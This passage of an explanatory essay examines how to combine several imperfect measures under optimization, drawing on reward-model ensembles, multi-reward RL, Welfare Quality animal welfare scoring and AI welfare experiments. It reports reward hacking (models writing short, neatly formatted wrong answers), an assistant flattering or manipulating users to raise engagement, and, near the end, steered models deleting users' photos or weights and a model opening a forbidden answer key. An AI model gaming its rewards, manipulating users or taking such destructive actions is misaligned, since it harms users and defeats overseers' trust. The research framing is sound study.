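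They predict the answers because they can ask only a small fraction of users. One platform found a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A predictor that weak can still be useful. If predicted and actual answers are both normally distributed, the post with the highest predicted answer out of 1,000 will on average get an actual answer 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. However, the prediction models draw partly on engagement data, so whatever raises the engagement term in the objective may also raise the predicted-answer term.

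Some results are encouraging. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent when it ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time. Facebook also removed some quality scores, such as the one for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were slightly more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with people staying on the platform longer, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

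Adding survey answers to the objective can improve what people see, but nobody has shown that it makes them happier. Even large changes to ranking usually moved measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no detectable effect.

### Panels of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the rules more directly for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A much larger model stood in for human judgement. In one test, a quarter of the training labels were wrong and the system picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. Selecting by the mean eventually made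 the answers worse, but selecting by the minimum or the penalized mean did not. The minimum protects against a bad answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after working with human preference data. Ensembles beat single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but the members shared some mistakes. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with 8 percent of the answers people had preferred. When they trained a summarizer, its summaries doubled in length. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so no way of combining their scores would have exposed the problem. The researchers also found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the alternatives.

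Work from 2026 explains why the choice of rule often matters so little. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty as limits or approximations of a single formula. For equally weighted scores it is:

combined score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In the example with three separate levers, the assistant would spend about 9.5 units on quality and half a unit on flattery with a β of 5. The rules differ only in how heavily they weight the lowest scores, so none of them helps if every score is wrong in the same direction.

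*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to average anyway: if the average is close enough to the true reward, gains on the average carry over to the true reward. But Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were that much better, so nobody can detect the error from the scores alone, however closely the judges agree.

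The cost of shared errors can be put as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

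Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer 10 percent of the time, and choosing by the minimum score did so 10.8 percent of the time, a difference well within chance. The model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent right, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result gives a company little reason to work on the formula before it has found measures that fail in different ways.

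Worst-case scoring can also be too cautious. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that without limits on what the true reward could be, such scoring makes every policy that does anything unfamiliar look equally bad. An assistant scored this way might never suggest chess to a man who hasn't played it.

### Training on several different rewards

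Visits, ratings and later judgement measure different things, so experiments with different kinds of reward are a closer comparison than ensembles, whose members are all meant to measure the same thing.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations, using one reward that scored its wording and another that scored its intent. As training raised either score, separate text-quality metrics improved and then declined. They located these turning points and trained the model to bring each score up to its turning point but no further. Their method increases a score's weight while the score is below its target and reduces it afterwards, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance.

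This is a more careful version of stopping at good enough, because it sets the target at the point where the measure stops being informative. But finding that point takes repeated checks against something more trustworthy. The turning points also moved when the researchers considered both scores together, so a company would have to look at ratings when setting a target for visits.

A limit on a learned score is only as reliable as the score itself. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports raising a safety score while keeping a helpfulness score above a floor of −0.647. Helpfulness on new data was −0.629, so the floor held, but a learned model produced both the safety and helpfulness scores.

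Fixed weights have done badly in recent experiments. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model equal rewards for a correct maths answer, the right format and a suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 percent. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a search agent, which used fewer resources and repeated itself less but got fewer answers right.

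Yuan and colleagues responded by shifting weight during training towards whichever reward was lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 56 percent before training, 38 percent after training with fixed weights and 61 percent after training with their method. They caution that adjusting the weights doesn't check whether the rewards are sound. A lagging happiness measure might deserve more weight or might just be noisy.

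Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They rewarded two language models for correct maths answers and for keeping the whole response under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The table shows how often the models solved a new problem in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14% | 8% |
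| Correctness only | 48% | 63% |
| Equal-weight average | 14% | 22% |
| Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 20% | 21% |
| Minimum of the two | 14% | 22% |
| Constrained optimization, adapted from the 2023 method | 14% | 22% |
| Brevity counted only if the answer is correct | 45% | 58% |

Under most of the failing rules, the models stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed rescaling rewards so that those that vary little still affect training, but that method also collapsed here.

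The larger model trained on the minimum did poorly even by the minimum's own standard. It ended up giving short, correct answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under the rule in the last row. It had apparently settled on guessing before it learned to solve problems briefly. Under the minimum, a short wrong answer earns nothing, but neither does a long correct one, and a bare guess is sometimes right. The lever example assumes that the assistant finds the best way to spend its effort, which real training may not do.

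The rule in the last row is:

score = main × (1 + λ × side) / (1 + λ)

With λ set to 1, a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. The company could use the man's later judgement as the main measure and visits as the side measure. Notifications would then score 0 on evenings he regrets, and a good evening would still score something even if he didn't come back the next day.

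The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a program can check a maths answer but nothing can check a later judgement in the same way. If the assistant can raise that judgement by persuading the man to expect less, making it the main measure increases the reward for doing so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs one reward that deserves priority. They suggest finding it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least, but they note that a reward chosen this way may not match the true goal.

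### Whether the weights are a value judgement

Even with these rules, how much a pleasant evening should count against a regret next month seems to be a question of values that a formula can't settle. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows a simple form of the trade-off. Loosening its limit on harm lowered the model's harmlessness score and raised its helpfulness score. The paper uses a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance, but someone with different priorities could reasonably have chosen another.

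Using one measure doesn't avoid the judgement, since it amounts to a weight of 1 on that measure and 0 on everything else. Taking the minimum isn't neutral either, because it depends on the units. If the company scores engagement out of 100 and everything else out of 10, engagement will almost never be the lowest number and will hardly count. Reward models trained on comparisons have a similar problem, because adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust their training to prevent these arbitrary shifts before they could take a meaningful minimum.

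Facts still limit which weights are sensible. A designer who believes the man's ratings matter most might want to give them half the weight, but in the lever example, any weight above a quarter makes flattery raise the objective more than quality does. A weight that reflects the designer's values can therefore leave the objective open to gaming. The designer may be able to express the same priority with less risk by setting limits on the other measures, or by counting ratings only when later judgement is good.

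The man could choose the priorities himself, as long as he does so before training and the assistant has no part in the conversation. Otherwise the assistant could talk him into valuing whatever is easiest to provide. Weights that adjust during training can also drift away from priorities that somebody chose deliberately. Yuan and colleagues tested a version that kept a stated preference for accuracy throughout, and it did about as well as the version without one, at 60 percent.

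Even choosing the wording of a survey can involve this kind of decision. Cunningham and colleagues cite former Facebook employees who claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook picked the question partly for the answers it expected, even though users gave their honest opinions.

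## How animal welfare assessment combines indicators

Farm animals can't answer surveys, so researchers have to infer their welfare from what they can observe, and the people who run certification schemes want a single verdict on each farm. *Aggregation of measures to produce an overall assessment of animal welfare* argues that welfare has many dimensions, so a verdict needs several measures, and that the importance of each dimension is partly a question of values. A company with visits, ratings and monthly surveys has a similar problem when it combines them into one measure.

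### Which indicators track wanting and which track liking

Nobody can assess an animal's feelings directly. But if feelings evolved to motivate behaviour, as *Anticipatory Behavior for a Mealworm Reward in Laying Hens* argues, then what animals prefer, avoid and give priority to should reveal something about how they feel. This reasoning works less well if an animal can want something without liking it. Gygax (2017), in *Wanting, liking and welfare*, applies that distinction to animals, in a paper on the role of feelings in controlling vertebrates' behaviour. Sorted by the same distinction, the usual indicators look roughly like this:

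| Indicator | Example | What it mainly tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference test | A hen chooses between two pens | Wanting, shaped by learning | It only ranks the options on offer |
| Effort test | A hen pushes a weighted door to reach a perch | Wanting | Strength and tiredness also matter |
| Behaviour before a reward | A hen grows restless at a signal for food | Wanting | Restlessness can also be frustration |
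| Behaviour during a reward | A rat licks its lips at sugar | Liking | Few rewards have a known reaction |
| Judgement-bias test | A rat responds to an ambiguous signal | Mood | A hungry animal may seem optimistic |
| Physiology | Heart rate, stress hormones | Arousal | Fear and excitement look alike |
| Health | Lameness, disease | Neither; a likely cause of suffering | It doesn't show how bad the animal feels |

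In a judgement-bias test, an animal learns that one sound means food and another means something unpleasant. Researchers then play a sound halfway between the two and see whether the animal behaves as if food is coming. According to *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare*, animals in a bad mood may interpret ambiguity pessimistically, which could worsen their mood. The test is useful for assessing an animal's general state, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure the animal gets from any particular thing.

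Some researchers define feelings partly by what an animal wants. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* defines a reward as "anything for which an animal will work" and says that rewards and the cues that predict them cause positive states. This gives experimenters something definite to test. But animals can work harder without feeling more pleasure, as the mice with extra dopamine did.

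As in the human experiments, drugs don't cleanly separate indicators of wanting from indicators of liking. In the mealworm study, blocking hens' opioid receptors reduced their anticipation of mealworms, which looks like wanting, even though opioids are usually associated with liking. The drug didn't change how much ordinary feed the hens ate, so a farmer who recorded only feed intake would have missed the effect.

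### From measures on the farm to an overall class

The most elaborate attempt to combine such indicators is Welfare Quality, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2009 and produced protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry. *Overall assessment of animal welfare* (Botreau, Veissier and Perny, 2009) describes its four principles, which are divided into 12 criteria. The table shows what inspectors record on a dairy farm.

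| Principle | Criteria | What inspectors record |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | No prolonged hunger; no prolonged thirst | Very lean cows; the number, flow and cleanliness of drinkers |
| Good housing | Comfort when resting; comfortable temperature; ease of movement | How cows lie down and how dirty they are; nothing for temperature; whether the farmer tethers them |
| Good health | No injuries; no disease; no pain from procedures | Lameness and skin damage; signs of disease and deaths; dehorning and tail docking |
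| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour; other behaviour; good relations with people; positive emotional state | Head butts; access to pasture; how close a person can get; how relaxed or happy the herd looks |

On a farm with 200 cows, this takes about seven and three-quarter hours, according to *Can animal based welfare assessment be simplified*.

The protocol includes no preference or effort test of what animals want, and only its last item, an observer's impression of the herd's mood, comes close to measuring pleasure. Veissier, Jensen and colleagues (2011) say in *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* that the project mostly understood welfare as how animals experience their surroundings, and took the strength of a preference to show how much the underlying feeling matters. But no preference test could compare being ill with being afraid of people,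 so the project asked experts to weigh such problems against each other.

The first of the three scoring steps turns the measures for each criterion into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is best, using a method that depends on the criterion. For lameness, the total is the percentage of severely lame cows plus 0.29 times the percentage of moderately lame cows. A herd with 5 percent severely lame and 50 percent moderately lame cows therefore has a total of 19.5, which is worse than the total of 10 for a herd with 10 percent severely lame cows and no moderately lame ones. A curve based on expert opinion converts this total into a score, which falls steeply at first, reaching 50 when 9 percent of cows are lame. For thirst, inspectors answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are enough drinkers and whether they are clean, and each combination of answers has a fixed score.

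The second step combines the criteria into a score for each principle, using a formula called a Choquet integral. This is a weighted average whose weights depend on which score is lowest. For good feeding on dairy farms, the weights are:

feeding = 0.73 × hunger score + 0.27 × thirst score, if the hunger score is lower

feeding = 0.12 × hunger score + 0.88 × thirst score, if the thirst score is lower

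Suppose a farmer installs better drinkers but feeds the cows less. Veissier and colleagues use a case like this to explain why the project limited compensation. The table applies the dairy weights to their numbers.

| | Thirst score | Hunger score | Plain average | Choquet integral | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 53 | 50 |
| After | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 45 | 25 |

A plain average treats the change as neutral, although the cows are now much hungrier. The minimum gives the farmer no credit for the water. The Choquet integral gives some credit, but not enough to offset the added hunger.

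The third step assigns the farm to one of four classes.

| Class | Required on every principle | Also required |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | More than 55 | More than 80 on two principles |
| Enhanced | More than 20 | More than 55 on two principles |
| Acceptable | More than 10 | More than 20 on three principles |
| Not classified | | |

Later studies use limits five points lower throughout.

These limits were set partly to fit what farms achieve. Botreau and colleagues tried five rules on 69 farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. The strictest, which required the same mark on all four principles, left 51 percent of the farms unclassified. The rule they chose left 14 percent unclassified and better matched the impressions of people who had visited the farms. Experts also made the lameness scoring more lenient after seeing real data. More than 12 percent of cows were lame on half the farms, which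 would originally have given those farms a score of 30 or less. Under the revised scoring, they scored up to 44 with no change in lameness.

Botreau and colleagues also found a way for a farmer to game the classes. Suppose a farm scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour. Raising health from 20 to 54 would help the cows a great deal but leave the farm in the "acceptable" class, while raising behaviour from 50 to 55 would move it up to "enhanced". They reply that a farmer would be unwise to leave health at 20, because losing one more point would make the farm unclassified. This seems mistaken, because their rule requires only three principles to reach 20 for the "acceptable" class, so the farm would drop back to that class.

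### Whether the drinkers decide the class

De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model*, applied the protocol to 196 Dutch dairy herds. Of the 179 herds they could classify, 16 were in the lowest class, 85 were acceptable, 78 were enhanced and none were excellent. They then replaced each herd's value on one measure at a time with the typical value from the class above, recalculated the results, and counted how many herds moved up.

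Providing enough water drinkers would have moved 13 of the 16 lowest-rated herds into a higher welfare class, four of them by two classes. Reducing the number of very lean cows would have moved up 11 herds, and reducing severe lameness only one. In one herd rated "acceptable," 47 percent of the cows were severely lame. Experts in two earlier surveys had ranked lameness as the most important measure of dairy cattle welfare.

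Much of this comes from the formula for feeding. A herd with a hunger score of 70, which is typical in Europe, and a thirst score of 3, the lowest on record, gets a feeding score of 11. If the farmer adds enough clean drinkers to raise the thirst score to 100, the feeding score rises to 78. If the herd scores 60 for housing, 30 for health and 35 for behaviour, the new drinkers alone move it from "acceptable" to "enhanced".

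Lameness is combined with other measures in more steps before it affects a herd's overall class. De Vries and colleagues describe a herd in which 29 percent of cows were severely lame, another 48 percent were moderately lame and more than half had lesions or swellings. The herd scored 14 for injuries, but its scores of 65 for disease and 52 for pain from procedures raised its health score to 26, too high to count toward putting it in the lowest class. The scoring limited how much better scores could offset the injuries, but still let them do so in part.

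Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating the iceberg*, found that the thirst score alone correctly predicted the overall class of 88 percent of 92 farms in England and Wales. By assessing only thirst, inspectors could in theory finish in 15 minutes. Heath and colleagues don't recommend this, because they think the result reflects the scoring system more than the cows' welfare. All the farms were in one of two classes, so guessing would also have been right fairly often.

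The largest of these studies, *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values* (De Graaf, Ampe and colleagues, 2018), covered 491 herds in ten countries. It set each measure to the worst and then the best value found in any herd.

| Measure | Herds that fell one class at the worst value | Herds that rose one class at the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Very lean cows | 53% | 5% |
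| Tethering | 38% | 3% |
| Length of drinking troughs | 26% | 19% |
| Observer's impression of mood | 24% | 7% |
| Cleanliness of drinkers | 23% | 8% |
| Lameness | 6% | 5% |
| Any single sign of disease | 1–2% | 0–1% |

Even if every cow were severely lame, only 10 percent of herds would drop a class. De Graaf and colleagues accept that some of these differences exist because experts meant certain measures to count for more. But they found that a measure's influence also depended on how many others shared its group. Leanness is the only measure of hunger, for example, while ten measures contribute to the disease score. They add that the drinker measures indicate at best a risk of thirst, and that nobody seems to have checked whether they predict thirst in cows.

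### The designers' reply

Two of the protocol's designers joined several of its critics to revise the scoring. In *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* (Lardy, Botreau and colleagues, 2023), they argue that the earlier tests were biased because they moved every measure to its best or worst value, which changes some measures far more than others. They add that changing one measure at a time from each herd's existing values misses interactions. They also defend the low sensitivity of the overall class, arguing that a system with 49 inputs and four classes will rarely respond to a change in one input.

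They largely agree on the main criticism, however. Under the original scoring, a farm where half the cows had mastitis, a painful udder infection, could score 64.5 out of 100 for disease if it had no other health problem. The revision gives each disorder its own score and combines only the three lowest, so a herd with 0 for one disorder and 100 for all the others now gets no more than 30. The revision also replaces the yes-or-no question about the number of water drinkers with a gradual scale, so adding one drinker no longer causes a sudden jump in the score.

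Lardy and colleagues tested both versions by shifting one input at a time from 500 starting points. In the new version, the number of water bowls hardly affected the overall class, but the cleanliness of the water points still mattered as much as any other input. This is partly because cleanliness is recorded as yes or no, so it can't shift by a small amount.

There is little evidence that the new version is better overall. It matched four scientists' opinions of 44 farms slightly better than the old one, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The two versions matched local vets' ratings of 60 Dutch farms about equally well. Experts can disagree so much that one calls a farm excellent and another puts it in the lowest class. The Welfare Quality Network, which maintains the protocol, was adding the new scoring to an updated version in 2023.

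### The Five Domains model

The main alternative, the Five Domains model, relies more on an assessor's judgement than on a formula. Researchers proposed it in 1994 to assess how planned experiments would affect animals, and others now use it for farm animals, pets and horses. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version. An assessor considers an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and interactions with its surroundings, other animals and people. The assessor then infers the fifth domain, the animal's mental state, from these four.

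An assessor who finds that a dog is dehydrated infers that it feels thirsty, and one who sees it playing infers that it is enjoying itself. *Operational Details of the Five Domains Model* recommends making these inferences cautiously and considering how well neuroscience supports each one. It also reports that animals in severe pain or hunger usually stop doing things they find rewarding, even when they have the opportunity. A weighted average would miss this interaction, because it would count the toys in a dog's kennel at full value even when severe pain makes them almost worthless to the dog.

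*The agency domain and behavioral interactions* argues that the Five Domains model focuses more on what animals experience than any other framework, including Welfare Quality. That makes it closer to a measure of happiness. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* points out that this focus depends on the view that only feelings count towards welfare. Veissier and colleagues report that many members of the public also care whether an animal lives a natural life. The same disagreement arises over whether the man's happiness includes anything beyond his own feelings.

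An assessor with this model would be unlikely to approve a herd in which every cow was lame, because they don't have to accept an absurd total. But two assessors may weigh the same facts differently, and an outsider can't easily check how. A company could have psychologists judge a sample of the man's evenings in this way, but not millions of conversations. If it trained a model to imitate their judgements, the assistant would be optimizing a proxy again.

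### How far the precedent applies to an AI

Welfare assessment supports using several kinds of indicator. *Time-Consuming, but Necessary* compared 96 measures on 51 English dairy farms and found that most correlations between them were weak to moderate, so inspectors can't drop many measures without losing information. Weak correlations could help a company, since measures that fail for different reasons are harder to game together. But they could also mean that the measures have little to do with a common underlying welfare. De Vries and colleagues deliberately chose about half their herds from the worst 5 percent on a health score based on routine records, such as deaths and milk quality, yet those herds ended up in much the same welfare classes as the others.

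The precedent also supports limiting compensation, but grouping indicators can undo that limit. If the company puts visits alone under wanting and ten survey questions under liking, then weights the two groups equally, a change in visits will affect the total ten times as much as the same change in one answer, although nobody decided that visits were so important. The company could detect this before training by using De Graaf and colleagues' method, which only requires changing each input and measuring how much the total changes.

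There is much less evidence about what happens when someone optimizes the score. The Dutch and European studies changed numbers on a computer and did not observe farmers trying to raise their class. A farmer can clean the troughs before an inspection or install another one, but has few other easy tricks, and the extra trough probably does the cows some good. An AI assistant has far more tricks, including some that do harm. Three researchers found a loophole in their own class limits with one example, so we should expect a system that searches for loopholes to find more.

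Welfare scientists also had no better standard than expert opinion for checking their totals. De Vries and colleagues say so directly, and Lardy and colleagues had to use the same standard to judge their revision. The company, however, can ask the man how he is, and it can keep some of his answers out of the score so that the assistant has no reason to influence them.

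## Testing whether the measures still agree under optimization

A held-out measure is one that the company records but never optimizes, such as an answer it keeps out of the score. If the man's visits rise while his held-out answers get worse, visits no longer track what the company cares about. The company should check for this before release by having the assistant optimize the score harder in planned steps, with a few hundred volunteers rather than all its users.

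### A procedure for finding where to stop

The company first chooses held-out measures that differ in kind from the target, because similar measures tend to fail together. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the Substack writer amandango proposes asking users how an interaction made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they wanted. These questions cover different ideas of well-being, but flattery could improve all three answers if the assistant asks straight after a conversation. A company that optimizes visits could instead record users' on-the-spot ratings, their sleep, and their answers to a researcher's question a month later. It should also write down in advance which result would make it stop, because a team that has watched visits climb for weeks will find reasons to discount a bad survey.

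Next, the company raises the optimization pressure in steps. A convenient way to do this is to have the assistant write several drafts of each reply and send the one that a model predicts will bring the user back soonest. The number of drafts sets the pressure, from none with a single draft to a lot with 256. The company assigns volunteers to the settings at random, so that differences between the groups come from the pressure rather than from who is in them. The company can't find a tactic that takes a week to work by choosing among drafts, so it should repeat the test with versions of the assistant saved at intervals during training.

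It then plots every measure at every step, both on average and for separate groups of users, because a model can learn to manipulate a small minority of users.

The next test reduces the pleasure to see whether pursuit falls. For a week, some consenting volunteers get duller conversations but the same notifications. If enjoyment brings people back, visits should drop once they notice the change. If visits hardly drop, either something else is bringing people back or visits are a poor measure of wanting. The greyscale TikTok test had the same ambiguity. The reverse test keeps the good conversations and removes the notifications, to show how much visits depend on cues.

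The company then withdraws the assistant from some volunteers for two weeks. The useful things to learn are whether they sleep better and see more of their friends than the people who kept it, and whether they come back without a reminder. Missing the assistant is weak evidence, since sadness at parting was hard to interpret in the month-long trial.

Finally, a researcher asks everyone again weeks later, including those who quit. In the invented example below, 400 people use each version for a month. Delayed endorsement is the share who say a month later that they would choose to spend those evenings the same way.

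| Drafts per reply | Visits per week | Rating on the spot (out of 10) | Fall in visits with duller conversation | Delayed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 41% | 66% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 36% | 68% |
| 64 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 17% | 61% |
| 256 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 5% | 47% |

The company should stop at 16 drafts, because delayed endorsement drops by 7 points between 16 and 64 drafts (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 13.6 points). With only 200 people per version, the company could not have distinguished that drop from chance. It also would not have known to stop from visits, which keep rising after 16 drafts, or from ratings, which level off without falling. The 2-point gain in delayed endorsement between 4 and 16 drafts could easily be chance, so a cautious company could stop at 4 and probably lose little.

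The duller conversation gives an earlier warning than delayed endorsement, which takes two months. At 64 drafts, people keep coming back even when the conversation gets worse, and the company can see this within weeks. Testing the five versions one after another would take ten months. Testing them all at once takes two months but exposes 400 people to the worst version.

### An experiment on language models

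The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes an experiment on language models in which researchers optimized one measure and tracked others. The Center takes no position on whether the models are conscious.

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains how the researchers measured preference. They showed a model two experiences, such as transcripts formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices they estimated an average value and a spread for each experience. In a standard model of this type:

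probability of choosing A = Φ((value of A − value of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number. If A has a value of 1.3, B has a value of −0.3, and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses A about 87 percent of the time.

The researchers behind *AI Wellbeing* also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these self-reports had an average correlation of 0.47 with the retrospective comparisons, and the agreement grew with scale. A correlation of 0.47 means that one measure accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in the other. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found that models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behaviour, but more in some conditions than others and only for certain models.

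The Center's researchers then searched for the inputs that models would prefer most strongly, which they call euphorics. They used reinforcement learning to write text and adjusted the pixels of images directly. The images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces. One text combines warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand.

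The search used only forced choices between two options, but the models' self-reports and the sentiment of their responses also became more positive. Gioino's *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026) reports that models shown a euphoric image were also less likely to stop a conversation. In contrived settings, models chose the optimized text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* mentions that models preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to curing cancer.

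### Two explanations for the agreement

The measures moved together, which the Center treats as evidence that choices, self-reports and sentiment all track the same underlying construct. If so, the search found inputs that improve that construct.

The inputs might instead change something that affects all the measures, as a drug might raise the man's visits, ratings and smiles together. A description of sunlight and laughter could put a model into a cheerful style of writing, which would then affect its choice between A and B, its score out of 7 and the tone of its next reply. The same network produces every answer after reading the same input, although the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* calls the metrics independent.

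Williams describes several forms such a lever could take. A model might represent what it prefers, what it judges to be valuable, or how the character it is playing would feel, without being in any pleasant or unpleasant state. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. Gioino reports the researchers' related caution that training rewards models for emotionally appropriate language.

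The stop button looks like better evidence because pressing it is an action. Models were more likely to end conversations they ranked as less happy, but Williams notes that the relationship was much stronger in some models than others. A model may also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate, and then describe the same conversation as sad.

The choice of a text over a human life could reflect an overwhelming preference for the experience. It could also be an extremal Goodhart effect, meaning that the search had pushed the forced-choice question beyond the range in which its answers were informative.

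Agreement after optimization does little to distinguish the two explanations because both predict it. Suppose a designer considers them equally likely, and expects all the measures to rise in 90 percent of such experiments if the measures share something real and in 80 percent if the inputs act on a common mechanism that raises them all. Seeing all the measures rise should increase the designer's confidence in the first explanation only from 50 to 53 percent. A clear divergence would have been more informative, since it would have shown that the measures can disagree.

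The size of the rise in self-reports also can't show whether the optimized inputs cause pleasure. With a correlation of 0.47 and normally distributed scores, inputs that raise preference by 3 standard deviations should raise self-reports by about 1.4 standard deviations. A much larger rise would show that the optimized inputs are unlike ordinary ones, but the cause could be intense pleasure or something else that strongly affects both measures.

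### Tests that could separate the explanations

A better test would raise the supposed state without giving the model anything cheerful to read. Williams proposes a painkiller test with three buttons. One amplifies an internal direction that may encode pleasantness, one reduces it, and one does nothing. The model can learn which is which only by pressing them. If the direction works like pleasure, the model should keep pressing the button that amplifies it, and press it more when it starts in a bad state. The model writes nothing between presses, so it can't judge its state by reading its own words.

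The Center's researchers let models choose repeatedly among four doors, and the models settled on the one with a euphoric image behind it. Williams objects that opening the door shows the model a picture but doesn't directly change its internal state. A shared factor that influences the different measures could therefore produce the same result.

He also proposes steering a model along the same direction after each move in a maze, without telling it which tiles are good. If the model learns to seek the tiles that came with positive steering, and keeps seeking them after the steering stops, the state works like a reward. Role-play needs a separate check, because if making a model act like a philosopher or an estate agent changes what it seems to enjoy, its apparent pleasures may belong to the character.

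Two experiments on pain have already tried parts of this approach. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified an internal direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The researchers amplified this direction in fine-tuned models during a button task based on studies of animals taking painkillers. The models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent otherwise. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return, so the researchers conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape. A state can evidently affect behaviour strongly without working as pain does in animals.

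Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, amplified the same pain direction in three models and asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet under the pain direction it chose to delete a user's photos over turning on a desk lamp at least 80 percent of the time. The models' internal activity contained information that their untrained self-reports left out. A simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, and the two smaller models reported the state without error after Ferrara trained them to.

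Self-reports therefore moved when models could read a pleasant input, but hardly at all when researchers changed a state from inside. This somewhat supports the common-lever explanation, because it suggests that self-reports depend largely on the text. The comparison is loose because it is between pleasure and pain, and because Ferrara found faint traces of joy and calm in some answers. A closer test would give a model neutral text, amplify the internal direction that predicts its preferences, and then check its self-reports and its use of the stop button.

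Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, suggest checking whether measures peak in the same situations, as well as whether they move in the same direction. They repeatedly rejected answers from the model Gemma 3 27B and, in another setting, had it talk to a user in crisis. Every indicator moved towards distress. But the replies sounded most frustrated when answers to ordinary requests were rejected, self-reported distress peaked with a dismissive conversation partner, and an internal measure of desperation peaked in the crisis. Jhaveri and colleagues think this reflects a family of related states rather than a single one. A company could likewise check whether the same evenings score highest on all its measures, even if every measure rises on average.

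Another experiment tested whether the state predicts behaviour elsewhere. The model misbehaved, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key, in 65 percent of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted the misbehaviour, but the frustration in the model's wording did not. Amplifying desperation directly did not reproduce the increase, however.

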